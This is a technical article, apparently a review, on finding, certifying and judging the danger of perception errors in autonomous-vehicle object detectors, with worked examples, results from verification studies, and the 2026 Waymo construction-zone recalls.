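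For numerical properties, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the failures are most spread out. The car's sideways position had the largest weight in that direction (0.74), followed by brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44). The paper first explains that a large weight means a property hardly matters, because failures occur across its whole range, but then concludes from the large weights that the detector is sensitive to these properties. The first interpretation makes more sense, because if a detector failed only at one brightness, the failures would not be spread out along the brightness axis at all.

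A table of failures also needs the successful runs for comparison. If 30 of 100 failures involve a white car, the colour matters only if white cars appeared in clearly fewer than 30% of all the scenes tested.

Warner and colleagues applied PCA and clustering to the errors that had caused collisions and found three groups. They then reconstructed a typical sequence of errors for each group. When replayed, these sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, which is much better evidence than the clustering alone.

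### Readable rules for success and failure

In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) derived human-readable rules from a detector's successes as well as its failures. They trained squeezeDet on 10,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, then wrote Scenic programs for four traffic scenarios. For each scenario, they generated 950 images to derive the rules and another 950 to test them.

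Software labelled each image correct or incorrect, then searched for scene conditions that predicted the label, using two methods. One, a decision tree, repeatedly splits the scenes by a property, such as whether a car is more than 11 m away. The other, anchors, starts from a single scene and searches for conditions that are enough to produce the same result in similar scenes. The team then added the best failure rule for each scenario to its Scenic program and generated 500 new images.

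| Scenario | Correct, all scenes | Correct, success rule | Incorrect, all scenes | Incorrect, failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car intruding over a traffic island | 65.3% | 89.4% | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| Car partly hiding another at a junction | 72.3% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging in front of a rising sun | 61.7% | 79.4% | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 89.6% | 96.2% | 10.4% | 57.3% |

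In the traffic-island scenario, the detector did well when the other car was more than about 11 m away. It usually failed when the car was a particular model within 8.84 m. This rule is useful because few engineers would have guessed that a closer car is harder to detect. The failure rule for the last scenario is less useful because it requires three specific car models and several narrow colour ranges.

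The rules also missed most failures, and some rules matched none of the incorrect detections in the test images. The rules describe conditions under which the detector is likely to fail, but it can also fail on scenes that don't match them. In the junction scenario, the game added pedestrians that the team could not control, and the detector often mistook them for cars.

Kim and colleagues labelled an image correct if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8. A detector that finds three of four cars and reports no false ones scores 0.86, so the image counts as correct despite the missed car. A cone test should instead label each cone separately. It might then produce a rule such as "the car behind is orange and the cone is more than 22 m away", which the engineer can check by changing only the colour or only the distance.

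### Retraining on counterexamples

The simplest use of counterexamples is to add them to the training data. In their 2018 study, Dreossi and colleagues trained squeezeDet on 1,500 artificial road scenes, made by pasting up to three cars onto photographs of roads. On 750 similar scenes, its precision and recall were both about 98%. They then found 1,500 counterexamples with each of several sampling methods, added half of each group to the training data and kept the other half for testing. The table shows results on a mixture of the test halves, averaged over five experiments.

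| Added to the training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 76% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 70% | 81% |
| Random counterexamples | 77% | 88% |
| Random counterexamples, kept dissimilar | 77% | 88% |
| Halton counterexamples | 80% | 88% |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 78% | 79% |

Counterexamples clearly helped more than altered copies of old images. However, the counterexamples were also new scenes, and the study did not test adding 750 new scenes that were not counterexamples. Some of the gain may therefore come from more varied data. The low recall after cross-entropy sampling fits the concern that adaptive searches produce failures that resemble one another.

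Searching only the combinations identified in the error table produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Retraining on 250 of the 329 worked about as well as retraining on 750 random counterexamples. Halton sampling found 287, which is odd because a method that only spreads scenes evenly should find failures at about the same rate as random sampling.

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the cycle of searching and retraining. The first three searches took 6, 14 and 26 hours, and they stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the increasing search time as an informal sign of progress. It does not prove that the remaining failures are rare or absent, because a search can also take longer when it covers the wrong places.

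### Testing and retraining an aircraft taxiing system

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, took TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental runway system, through a full cycle of analysis and redesign. TaxiNet's neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The aircraft started each run up to 8 m from the centreline. It had to come within 1.5 m of the line in 10 seconds and stay within that distance until the run ended at 30 seconds. The tests varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day.

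Plots of the results showed that TaxiNet did poorly in the early morning and that the aircraft left the runway near an intersection about 1,450 m along it. In clear weather, the aircraft's own shadow also made the afternoon results erratic, and the fluctuations disappeared when the team switched off shadows in the simulator. When the team reran the failures with the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every run met the requirement, so errors in those estimates had caused the failures.

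They retrained the network in three ways, using as many images as Boeing had used for the original:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

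Most of the improvement came from replacing the training data with a wide range of ordinary scenes, not from training on failures. Concentrating training on the two difficult areas improved the network's performance there, but made it worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

The study also includes the comparison missing from the 2018 experiment. The team took the version that met the requirement in 82% of runs and enlarged its training data by a fifth in different ways. Adding more ordinary scenes raised the result to 85%. Adding failures found by a cross-entropy search left it at 82%, and adding images of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%. Counterexamples are therefore not always the best images to add.

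### Checking the repair

A network uses the same weights for every scene, so training it on one kind of failure can change its output on other scenes. If an engineer adds hundreds of images to the training set in which the network mistook an orange car for a cone, it may learn to give lower scores to orange objects in general and start missing orange cones.

The ordinary test set may not reveal such damage. In the 2018 study, the best version after two cycles had a precision of 86% on the first group of counterexamples. After a third cycle with the same proportion of added images, precision on that group fell to 75%, although it stayed at 99% on the original test scenes. Engineers should therefore test the model again on every earlier group of counterexamples after each round of retraining.

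Those old scenes can't show whether the repair works in new ones. Holding back half of the counterexamples for testing may not be enough if the search produced near-duplicates, because the network will have trained on almost the same images. It is safer to hold back whole groups, such as all scenes with one car model or one street, and to run a new search against the retrained network, which may fail in different scenes than before.

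The engineer also needs a fresh random sample to estimate the new failure rate. Reusing the old 300 scenes after fixing the failures in them would almost guarantee a good result, and the 1% limit would no longer hold. Running the old and new detectors on the same fresh scenes shows which misses retraining fixed and which it introduced. Suppose that, out of 10,000 cones, the old detector misses all 20 that are in front of orange cars. If retraining fixes those 20 misses but causes new ones for 0.5% of the remaining cones, the new detector misses about 30 more cones than the old one.

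## Proving that no small change causes an error

Certification is a mathematical proof that a detector's output stays within limits for every perturbation in a stated range. This is stricter than random testing, where a long series of tests without a miss only limits how often the detector is likely to fail. Suppose an engineer moves a cone sideways in steps of 1 cm, and the detector finds it at all 61 positions from −0.3 to +0.3 m. It could still miss the cone at 12.4 cm, and smaller steps would only narrow the gaps. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of rotating an image to a million angles between 0° and 90°. An error could still lie in one of the gaps, each 0.00009° wide.

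A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no change within a stated range causes an error. It finds a proof, finds a counterexample or stops without an answer. A proof doesn't cover changes outside the stated range.

### Interval bounds worked by hand

The simplest method carries a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a tiny network that looks at two pixels, one on the cone with brightness a and one on the road behind it with brightness b:

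h₁ = ReLU(2a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(a − b)

z = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, replaces negative values with zero. A positive z means "cone". In the original image a is 0.7 and b is 0.6, so z is 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.4. Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1 in either direction:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| h₁ | 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1 |
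| h₂ | 0, because 0.6 − 0.7 is negative | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| z | 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.1 | 1.1 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.8 |

The calculated lower limit for z is −0.1. Because this is negative, the calculation doesn't prove that the network is safe, although it is safe, since z never falls below 0.2. The calculation gets −0.1 by combining the lowest h₁, which needs a = 0.6, with the highest h₂, which needs a = 0.8, but the pixel can't have both values at once.

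The verifier can remedy this by halving both ranges and checking the four combinations separately. The lower limits for z are then 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which completes the proof. Halving the range of every pixel is impractical for a real image, since even 100 pixels would give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers therefore often split on whether a particular ReLU outputs zero or a positive value.

The other remedy is to keep track of how each quantity depends on the pixels. Within these ranges, h₂ is never more than 0.75(a − b) + 0.075, and h₁ is always 2a − b. Substituting both gives

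z ≥ 1.25a − 0.25b − 0.375

The right-hand side is lowest at a = 0.6 and b = 0.7, where it equals 0.2. This proves the network safe without any splitting. The limit happens to be exact here, but in large networks such limits are usually too low, so verifiers combine them with splitting.

### From a range of poses to a set of images

The example above starts from ranges of pixel values, but an engineer usually wants a proof for a range of positions or angles. The verifier must first compute which images those poses can produce.

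Suppose a cone appears as one bright pixel in a row of five, with dark road in the other four, and slides from one end of the row to the other. Each pixel is dark in some images and bright in others, so its range is 0 to 1. If the verifier treats the pixels separately, it has to consider all 32 combinations of dark and bright, although only five show one cone. One of the others is completely dark, and a good detector should find nothing there, so the verifier can never prove that the detector always finds the cone.

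The pixels therefore have to stay linked to the pose or property that changes them. Mohapatra and colleagues do this by adding layers in front of the network that turn a property, such as hue or rotation angle, into pixel values. For a fully saturated colour, with the hue H in units of 60° and between 0 and 4, the red value is

red = 1 − ReLU(H − 1) + ReLU(H − 2)

The red value stays at its maximum as the hue moves from red to yellow, falls to zero by green and stays there up to blue. The verifier now varies one number instead of thousands of pixels. On image classifiers, Mohapatra and colleagues could rule out errors over ranges roughly 100 to 1,000 times larger than when they treated the pixels separately. In the orange-car scene, an engineer could apply such a layer to the car's pixels alone and try to verify every hue from red to yellow. Movement is harder to describe, because it mixes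 neighbouring pixels and uncovers parts of the background.

### Certified distance from a known shape

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) does not use a trained detector. It calculates a set of poses that must contain the camera's true pose, based on a black-and-white event-camera image and the exact shape of a target, such as a road sign.

Before the drive, their software divides the possible poses into boxes. For each box, it finds all the pixels the target could cover, using reachability analysis, which calculates a region guaranteed to contain every possible result. When an image arrives, the software discards the boxes that could not have produced it. It then uses the visible corners of the target to narrow down the poses in the remaining boxes.

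In a simulated aircraft landing with 100 random poses, the final set covered on average 0.16% to 0.64% of the original range of poses, depending on which runway marking served as the target. Each image took two to three seconds, after 0.2 to 1.9 hours of preparation. Another test used 138 real images of a slow-moving-vehicle sign between 0.5 and 1.5 m from the camera. The final set averaged 5.5% of the range in 3.4 seconds, or 1.2% in 2.1 seconds with some of the noise removed. The final set contained the true pose every time.

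Those percentages measure volume across a pose's six coordinates, so even a small one can leave a wide range for each coordinate. If all six ranges shrank equally, a set with 1.2% of the volume would keep 48% of each range (0.48⁶ = 0.012). The distance to the sign would then be known only to within about half a metre.

The guarantee also assumes that the target is clearly visible, that noise affects only a limited number of pixels, and that the noise doesn't erase the target's edges. Ladner and colleagues build their targets from flat polygons, so a cone would need many narrow faces and an allowance for its curved surface. The software would also need the design of the particular cone in the image.

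### Camera motion over flat scenes

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) try to prove that an existing network's answer stays the same when the camera moves within a given range. A homography is the formula that converts one view of a flat surface into another. As long as the scene is flat, it gives the value of every pixel for every camera pose in that range.

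To limit a pixel's value between tested poses, the team calculates the fastest rate at which it can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 at a camera angle of 0° and 0.54 at 0.1°, and can change by at most 2 per degree. Between those angles it cannot exceed

(0.50 + 0.54) ÷ 2 + 2 × 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.62

Another reading of 0.53 at 0.05° lowers the limit to 0.585. The software repeats this until the limits are tight enough. It then gives the verifier upper and lower limits that depend on the camera angle, so the pixels stay linked through that angle.

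Durand and colleagues tested image classifiers from earlier verification competitions on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table shows the share of images for which they proved that a correct answer would not change.

| Camera change | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0° to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0° to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
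| Yaw, 0° to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Average running time | 50 seconds | 32 minutes | 94 minutes |

Of the traffic sign checks, 178 ran out of time, so the zeros do not mean that every sign has a known failure. Proofs are easier for smaller ranges. For the digits, the certified share rose from 25% for a yaw of up to 5° to 76% for up to 1°. A network that detects whether a runway is visible did worse, with 16% of images certified for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°.

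The method suits road signs because a sign is flat. A cone stands up from the road, and when the camera moves sideways, the cone shifts further in the image than a car behind it. No single homography can produce that change.

However, the formula is exact for any scene, including one with cones, if the camera turns about its own centre without moving. It could therefore cover a camera that tilts in its mount, as long as the lens hardly moves. Braking is harder to cover, because the pitching car also moves the camera up or down. If the camera drops by 3 cm, a cone 20 m away shifts by 1.5 pixels in the image and a car 40 m away by 0.75. A proof has to include this difference, even though it is less than a pixel.

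### Joint limits on keypoints

Suppose a keypoint network marks the tip and base of a cone that is 35 pixels tall, and an engineer wants the height to be correct to within 2 pixels. For a cone 20 m away, that would keep the estimated distance between 18.9 and 21.2 m. If the verifier checks each point separately, it can allow each an error of only 1 pixel, because the points could move in opposite directions. It then rejects a result in which both points move up by 2 pixels, even though the height stays the same. A joint limit on the difference between the two errors would accept that result.

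*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies keypoints jointly in this way. Its network finds 23 keypoints on a parked aircraft. The network has about 657,000 parameters (adjustable values) and takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, a grid of scores whose highest value marks the point. The verifier calculates a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce for a given range of image changes, then searches it for one that would break the joint limit. If there is none, the network is robust for that range. If there is one, the answer is unknown, because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

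The team pasted people and vehicles into 200 images. The table shows the results for one added object that doesn't cover the aircraft. The percentages include only images that met the limit before the change.

| Allowed rotation error | Proved jointly | Proved separately | Passed 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| 5° | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 2° | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
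| 1° | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

The limits on position shrink in proportion, from 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third to a tenth of those values. At the strictest limit, most images pass the random tests but have no proof, and Luo and Liu attribute this gap to the oversized set of heatmaps. Proof is harder when objects partly hide the aircraft. At the loosest limit, the share of cases proved fell from 95% with one edited image to 52% with four, while the average time rose from 40 to 231 seconds.

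These proofs cover every blend of the original image and the edited ones, but not every object that could appear near the aircraft. For example, they cover a half-transparent truck but not the same truck a metre further left. Blending does produce the intermediate levels of brightness, and Luo and Liu report success rates for brightness similar to those for objects beside the aircraft. However, the brightness changed by at most 2 levels out of 255, and the contrast by at most 1%. Moving a cone from sun into shade can easily cut its brightness by three quarters.

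### Proofs for full detectors

An object detector outputs boxes, so a proof has to show that at least one of them still fits the cone. *VerifIoU* (2024) does this for a network that draws a single box around a runway. It calculates limits for the edges of the box, then the lowest possible overlap (IoU) with the correct box.

The second step can also be too loose. Suppose the correct box around a cone is 15 by 35 pixels, and each edge of the predicted box is at most 1 pixel off. The shared area is at least 13 × 33 = 429 square pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 17 × 37 = 629. If the verifier limits each quantity separately, the lowest overlap is

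429 ÷ (525 + 629 − 429) = 0.59

But no box can be both the smallest and the largest at once. The true minimum overlap is 429 ÷ 525 = 0.82, which occurs when all four edges move inwards. If a match requires an overlap of 0.7, only the second calculation proves that the box will always match. *VerifIoU* compares both approaches and finds that bounding the overlap as a whole works better overall.

With many boxes, the verifier also has to account for duplicate removal. Suppose two boxes on neighbouring cones overlap by more than the limit, and the first box's score can range from 0.55 to 0.65 and the second's from 0.50 to 0.60. Either score can be higher, so duplicate removal might delete either box, and the proof has to cover both cases. Proving that one particular box always survives would be enough, but this may be impossible even if the detector always finds the cone, because a different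 cell of the output grid may detect the cone when it moves.

VerifIoU leaves duplicate removal and the YOLO detectors to future work. *LipSSD* (2026), which trains detectors to resist deliberate attacks, describes formal proofs as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

### Statistical certificates from random smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and combines the outputs. It works with networks of any size because it treats them as a black box. *Detection as Regression* (2020) applies it to detectors by taking the median of each box coordinate. The paper's guarantee covers small changes to pixel values, but the same method works for camera motion if random camera movements replace the pixel noise.

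For example, suppose the system renders a scene at 1,000 random pitch angles, with a standard deviation of 1°, and takes the median of the estimated distances to a cone. If the camera's actual pitch then changes by up to 0.5°, the true median must stay between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original distribution. If those percentiles are 19.6 and 20.5 m, the distance estimate cannot leave that range. A missed cone can count as an infinite distance, so if the detector misses it in more than 31% of the rendered images, the estimate has no upper limit.

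The system estimates the percentiles from a limited sample, so this certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. It also applies to the smoothed system, not the original network, so the car would have to run the detector many times for each image.

Another obstacle is producing the images that a moved camera would take. According to Durand and colleagues, existing smoothing methods for camera motion need a point cloud of the scene. If the camera only rotates, a single image would be enough, except for the strips at the edges that the original image doesn't cover.

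### What verifiers could handle in 2026

A yearly competition shows current limits most clearly, because it tests every verifier on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and the table shows those of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on six sets of image problems.

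| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Indoor objects with camera motion (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | Under 0.1 million | 123 | 0 | 77 |
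| Reduced YOLOv2 detector | Not clearly stated | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The number of parameters in a network does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. The verifier solved every problem for the largest network, though some of those problems changed only one pixel. It proved nothing for the much smaller traffic-sign networks, mostly because they do fail within the stated range. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but it also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition. A proof's reliability depends on the software that produces it, and even the winner gave one incorrect or unsupported answer.

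The YOLO problems are the closest to cone detection. The verifier has to prove that at least one of the network's 845 boxes still has the right object label and a high enough score. The check applies to the raw output, before duplicate removal. The images are only 52 pixels wide. Shrinking an image 1,600 pixels wide to that width would reduce a cone 35 pixels tall to about one pixel.

MetaRoom is the only set in the table with real changes of camera pose. Its high success rate applies to tiny ranges, typically 0.01 mm of movement or 0.00025° of rotation in either direction. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that rotation shifts the image by 0.004 pixels. A braking and accelerating car pitches from 2.5° down to 1.2° up, a range of 3.7°. Each proof would span 0.0005°, so covering that range would take 7,400 proofs for one cone in one position, even if nothing else in the scene changed.

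## Judging whether a perception error endangers the car

A detector that misses a cone 60 m away may still find it in plenty of time, while a miss at 25 m can send the car into a work zone. The danger also depends on the car's speed and how long the error lasts. Some errors make no difference, because the planner would have done the same thing without them.

### Stopping distance

A car travels some way before its brakes act and further while it slows down:

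stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The table assumes a delay of 0.5 s and firm braking at 5 m/s². The last column uses the 1,000-pixel focal length from the earlier examples.

| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total | Height of a 0.7 m cone at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 47 pixels |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | 30 m | 23 pixels |
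| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 10 m | 40 m | 50 m | 14 pixels |
| 29 m/s (104 km/h) | 14.5 m | 84 m | 99 m | 7 pixels |

The nuScenes benchmark's 30 m limit for cones is just enough for a car travelling at 15 m/s to stop in time. A car at motorway speed would need to see cones 99 m away, and still 67 m away with emergency braking at 8 m/s².

If the next lane is free, the car can steer around the cones instead. Moving 3.5 m sideways takes about 2.6 s if the sideways acceleration is limited to 2 m/s². Including the delay, the car travels 47 m at 15 m/s and 91 m at 29 m/s, so steering saves little distance even on a motorway.

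### The cost of a late or wrong detection

Suppose a car at 15 m/s should react to a cone when it is 30 m away, and its detector processes ten frames per second. An error leaves less room, so the car has to brake harder:

| Error | Distance left when the brakes act | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| Cone seems 10% too far away | 19.8 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| Cone missed for 5 frames | 15 m | 7.5 m/s² |
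| Cone missed for 10 frames | 7.5 m | 15 m/s² |

Tyres on dry asphalt can slow a car at roughly 8 m/s². The car can therefore easily stop in time despite the distance error, but only barely after the five missed frames. After ten missed frames, it would reach the cone at about 10 m/s even with emergency braking.

A cone is light, so hitting it is usually less dangerous than hitting whatever it protects, such as workers or a broken-down car. If the first cone stands 20 m in front of a parked truck, a car that reaches the cone still has 20 m to stop before the truck. An engineer should therefore measure the remaining distance to both the cone and whatever it protects.

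If the system detects a cone that isn't there, or judges a real one to be closer than it is, the car can brake hard unnecessarily and surprise the driver behind, or change lanes too early, as in the Berkeley crash.

### How tracking absorbs brief misses

Tracking software links the detections of an object in successive frames. Cones don't move, so once the software has located a cone, it can use the car's movement to predict the cone's position in frames where the detector misses it.

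A tracker might accept a cone after three detections in a row and drop it after five misses in a row. Once it has accepted the cone, it can miss four frames in a row and still report the cone to the planner. It protects much less against misses before then. If the detector finds the cone in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the tracker accepts it after 3.7 frames on average. If a perturbation lowers the detection rate to 50%, the average wait rises to 14 frames. At 29 m/s and 10 frames per second, the car travels 11 m during the shorter wait and 41 m during the longer one.

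A more lenient tracker could accept a cone after one detection, but it would also pass on more false alarms. Similarly, if the tracker kept cones for longer after detections stopped, the car would go on avoiding false cones, or real ones that a road crew has just removed.

### Misses with a shared cause

The protection from tracking depends on whether misses are independent. Suppose a detector misses cones in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is

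0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If they all come from a lasting cause, such as a background that hides one cone in ten throughout the car's approach, the chance is 10%. The detector's recall is 90% in both cases.

Real detectors will fall somewhere in between, but even a small share of lasting misses dominates the result:

| Share of misses with a lasting cause | Chance of missing a cone five times in a row |
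|---|---|
| None | 0.001% |
| One tenth | 1% |
| Half | 5% |
| All | 10% |

The type of perturbation gives some idea of how long a miss will last. When a test car moving at 15 m/s is 30 m from a cone, the cone's base moves down the image by nearly 3 pixels from one frame to the next. A miss that depends on the cone's exact alignment with the pixel grid may therefore disappear in the next frame. The background changes much more slowly. If a cone stands 2 m to the side of the test car's path, with an orange car 10 m behind it, the point on the orange car directly behind the cone moves by only 0.7 m as the test car approaches from 30 m to 15 m. The cone probably has an orange background for that whole second, or ten frames.

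A second sensor also helps most when its misses are independent of the first sensor's. If a camera and a lidar detector each miss 10% of cones independently, both miss the same cone only 1% of the time. But if half of each detector's misses are cones that another object hides from both sensors, and the rest are independent, both miss the same cone 5.3% of the time. Lidar is useful when a cone stands against an orange background, which affects only the camera, but distance affects both sensors. The beams of the nuScenes lidar are about 2.2 m apart at 99 m, so a single scan would hit only about one in three 0.7 m cones at that range. Newer lidars with more beams hit a larger share.

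In a network that fuses camera and lidar data, a misleading camera image could lower the detection score of a cone that the lidar recorded clearly. Engineers should test the combined output instead of assuming that either sensor will correct the other's errors.

### Do errors last as the car approaches?

Researchers have debated a similar question about deliberately altered road signs. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car would usually read such a sign correctly, because its moving camera sees the sign from many distances and angles, and an alteration that fools a network in one picture would fail in most others.

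In one experiment, researchers photographed stop signs from a car, altered 100 of the photographs in three ways to fool the YOLO detector, and printed the signs on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% to 57% of the altered ones, depending on the method. At 1.5 m, it detected 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% to 33% of the altered ones, so the alterations had lost their effect.

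These results only weakly support the paper's title. At the shorter distance, two of the three methods still cut detection roughly in half. At the longer distance, the detector missed most signs, altered or not. Missing 72% of ordinary stop signs is a more basic problem for a car than missing altered ones.

Lu and colleagues left open whether an alteration could work from most viewpoints, and in 2018 several research groups showed that it could. They designed their alterations for many distances, angles and lighting conditions at once, and networks misread the resulting signs through much of a car's approach. The earlier alterations had stopped working as the camera moved because they were designed for only one view, so a moving camera does not protect a car in general.

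An accidental error that depends on a fine pattern of pixels will probably be brief, as in the 2017 experiment, because nobody designed the pattern to work from every viewpoint. But a large area of one colour looks similar from 40 m and from 20 m, so the errors it causes could last as long as those in the 2018 experiments. The 2018 experiments show that lasting errors are possible, but not how often they arise by accident.

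An engineer can check whether a detection failure endangers the car by rendering the whole approach for each failing scene. For a car at 15 m/s with ten frames per second, that means an image every 1.5 m, or 34 images between 60 m and 10.5 m. Six misses in a row, starting at 33 m, would make the example tracker drop the cone just when the car should be braking, while six misses scattered over the approach would hardly matter. Recall is 82% in both cases, so the engineer should also record the longest run of misses and the distance at which it begins.

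### Finding the errors that change the car's action

A planner can also help to identify dangerous errors. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use one to decide where a detector should look more closely. Their method works on each camera frame as follows:

1. Run the detector on a small, low-resolution copy of the image and let the planner choose an action: keep going, slow down or brake hard.
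2. Insert an imaginary object at many places on the road, one at a time, and record where it would change the action.
3. Run the detector at higher resolution on those places, and on the detected objects that led to the current action.
4. Let the planner choose again, and repeat until no new areas need checking.

The planner in the main tests considers objects up to 80 m ahead and 1.2 m to either side of the car's path. It slows down if stopping in time would require a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². For a stationary object and a car at 15 m/s, ignoring any delay, hard braking starts at a distance of about 32 m. If the car is not yet slowing down, detecting a missed object anywhere in the 80 m corridor would change the planner's action. If the car is already slowing down, only detecting an object within 32 m would change it, and if the car is already braking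 hard, detecting another object would have no effect.

On three driving datasets, the method chose the same action as full high-resolution detection in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. It also found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking but that the low-resolution detector had missed. The high-resolution detector could not find most of the rest either. In 465 simulated drives, about two ended in a preventable collision, compared with about five for full high-resolution detection, but these numbers are too small to show a real difference.

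In a control test, Pham Cong and colleagues shifted the image by a single pixel, and the planner's action changed in 0.8% to 1.3% of frames, even with full high-resolution detection. These percentages don't show whether the changes lasted long enough to matter, and the main detector had been trained on COCO, which has no cones.

The same idea can sort the results of a cone test. For each missed cone, the engineer gives the planner the true scene with and without that cone and checks whether the action changes. But removing cones one at a time can be misleading. If three cones block a lane and one is removed, the car will still stop for the other two, so none of the three seems to matter. Yet an orange car behind them could make the detector miss all three. The engineer should therefore also remove groups of cones that the detector could miss for the same reason.

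The result also depends on the planner. A cone 2 m to the side lies outside the braking corridor described above, so a planner using that corridor would ignore it, even though the cone may mark the edge of a closed lane that the car must not enter.

### Waymo's construction-zone events

Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis, had this kind of problem on American freeways in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 events. On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane and into active construction.

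Waymo recalled all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel. It filed the recall on 17 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating the software by 29 June. The report's estimate that 100% of the cars had the defect means that they all ran the affected software, not that they entered every closed lane they met.

The report's section on the cause is blank. According to its description of the defect, the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* opens by mentioning only the failed recognition, which makes the events sound more like a detection problem than the report does. The repair addressed both explanations by improving recognition, giving construction zones higher priority and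 making the car slow down when it might be in one.

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the problem, and cones marked the lanes that the three cars entered on 9 November. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had already criticised the company's hurried repairs after the June recall.

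On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. On 19 November, it filed another recall, covering 4,488 cars of two generations. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still working on a permanent repair. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

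None of this establishes that Waymo's detectors are sensitive to small changes in cones, because at least three faults could send a car between two cones. The detector might miss the cones. It might detect them, but other software might not classify the lane as closed, since the gap between them is wide enough to drive through. Or the software might classify the lane as closed and the car might enter anyway to avoid something it ranks as more dangerous, which is the report's first explanation.

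The dates suggest shared causes. Twelve of the 13 events in the June recall happened on two days, and three of the 11 later events happened on one day. Cars with the same software that meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, whether in detection or planning, so the events can't count as independent failures. They also don't give a failure rate, because that would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly.

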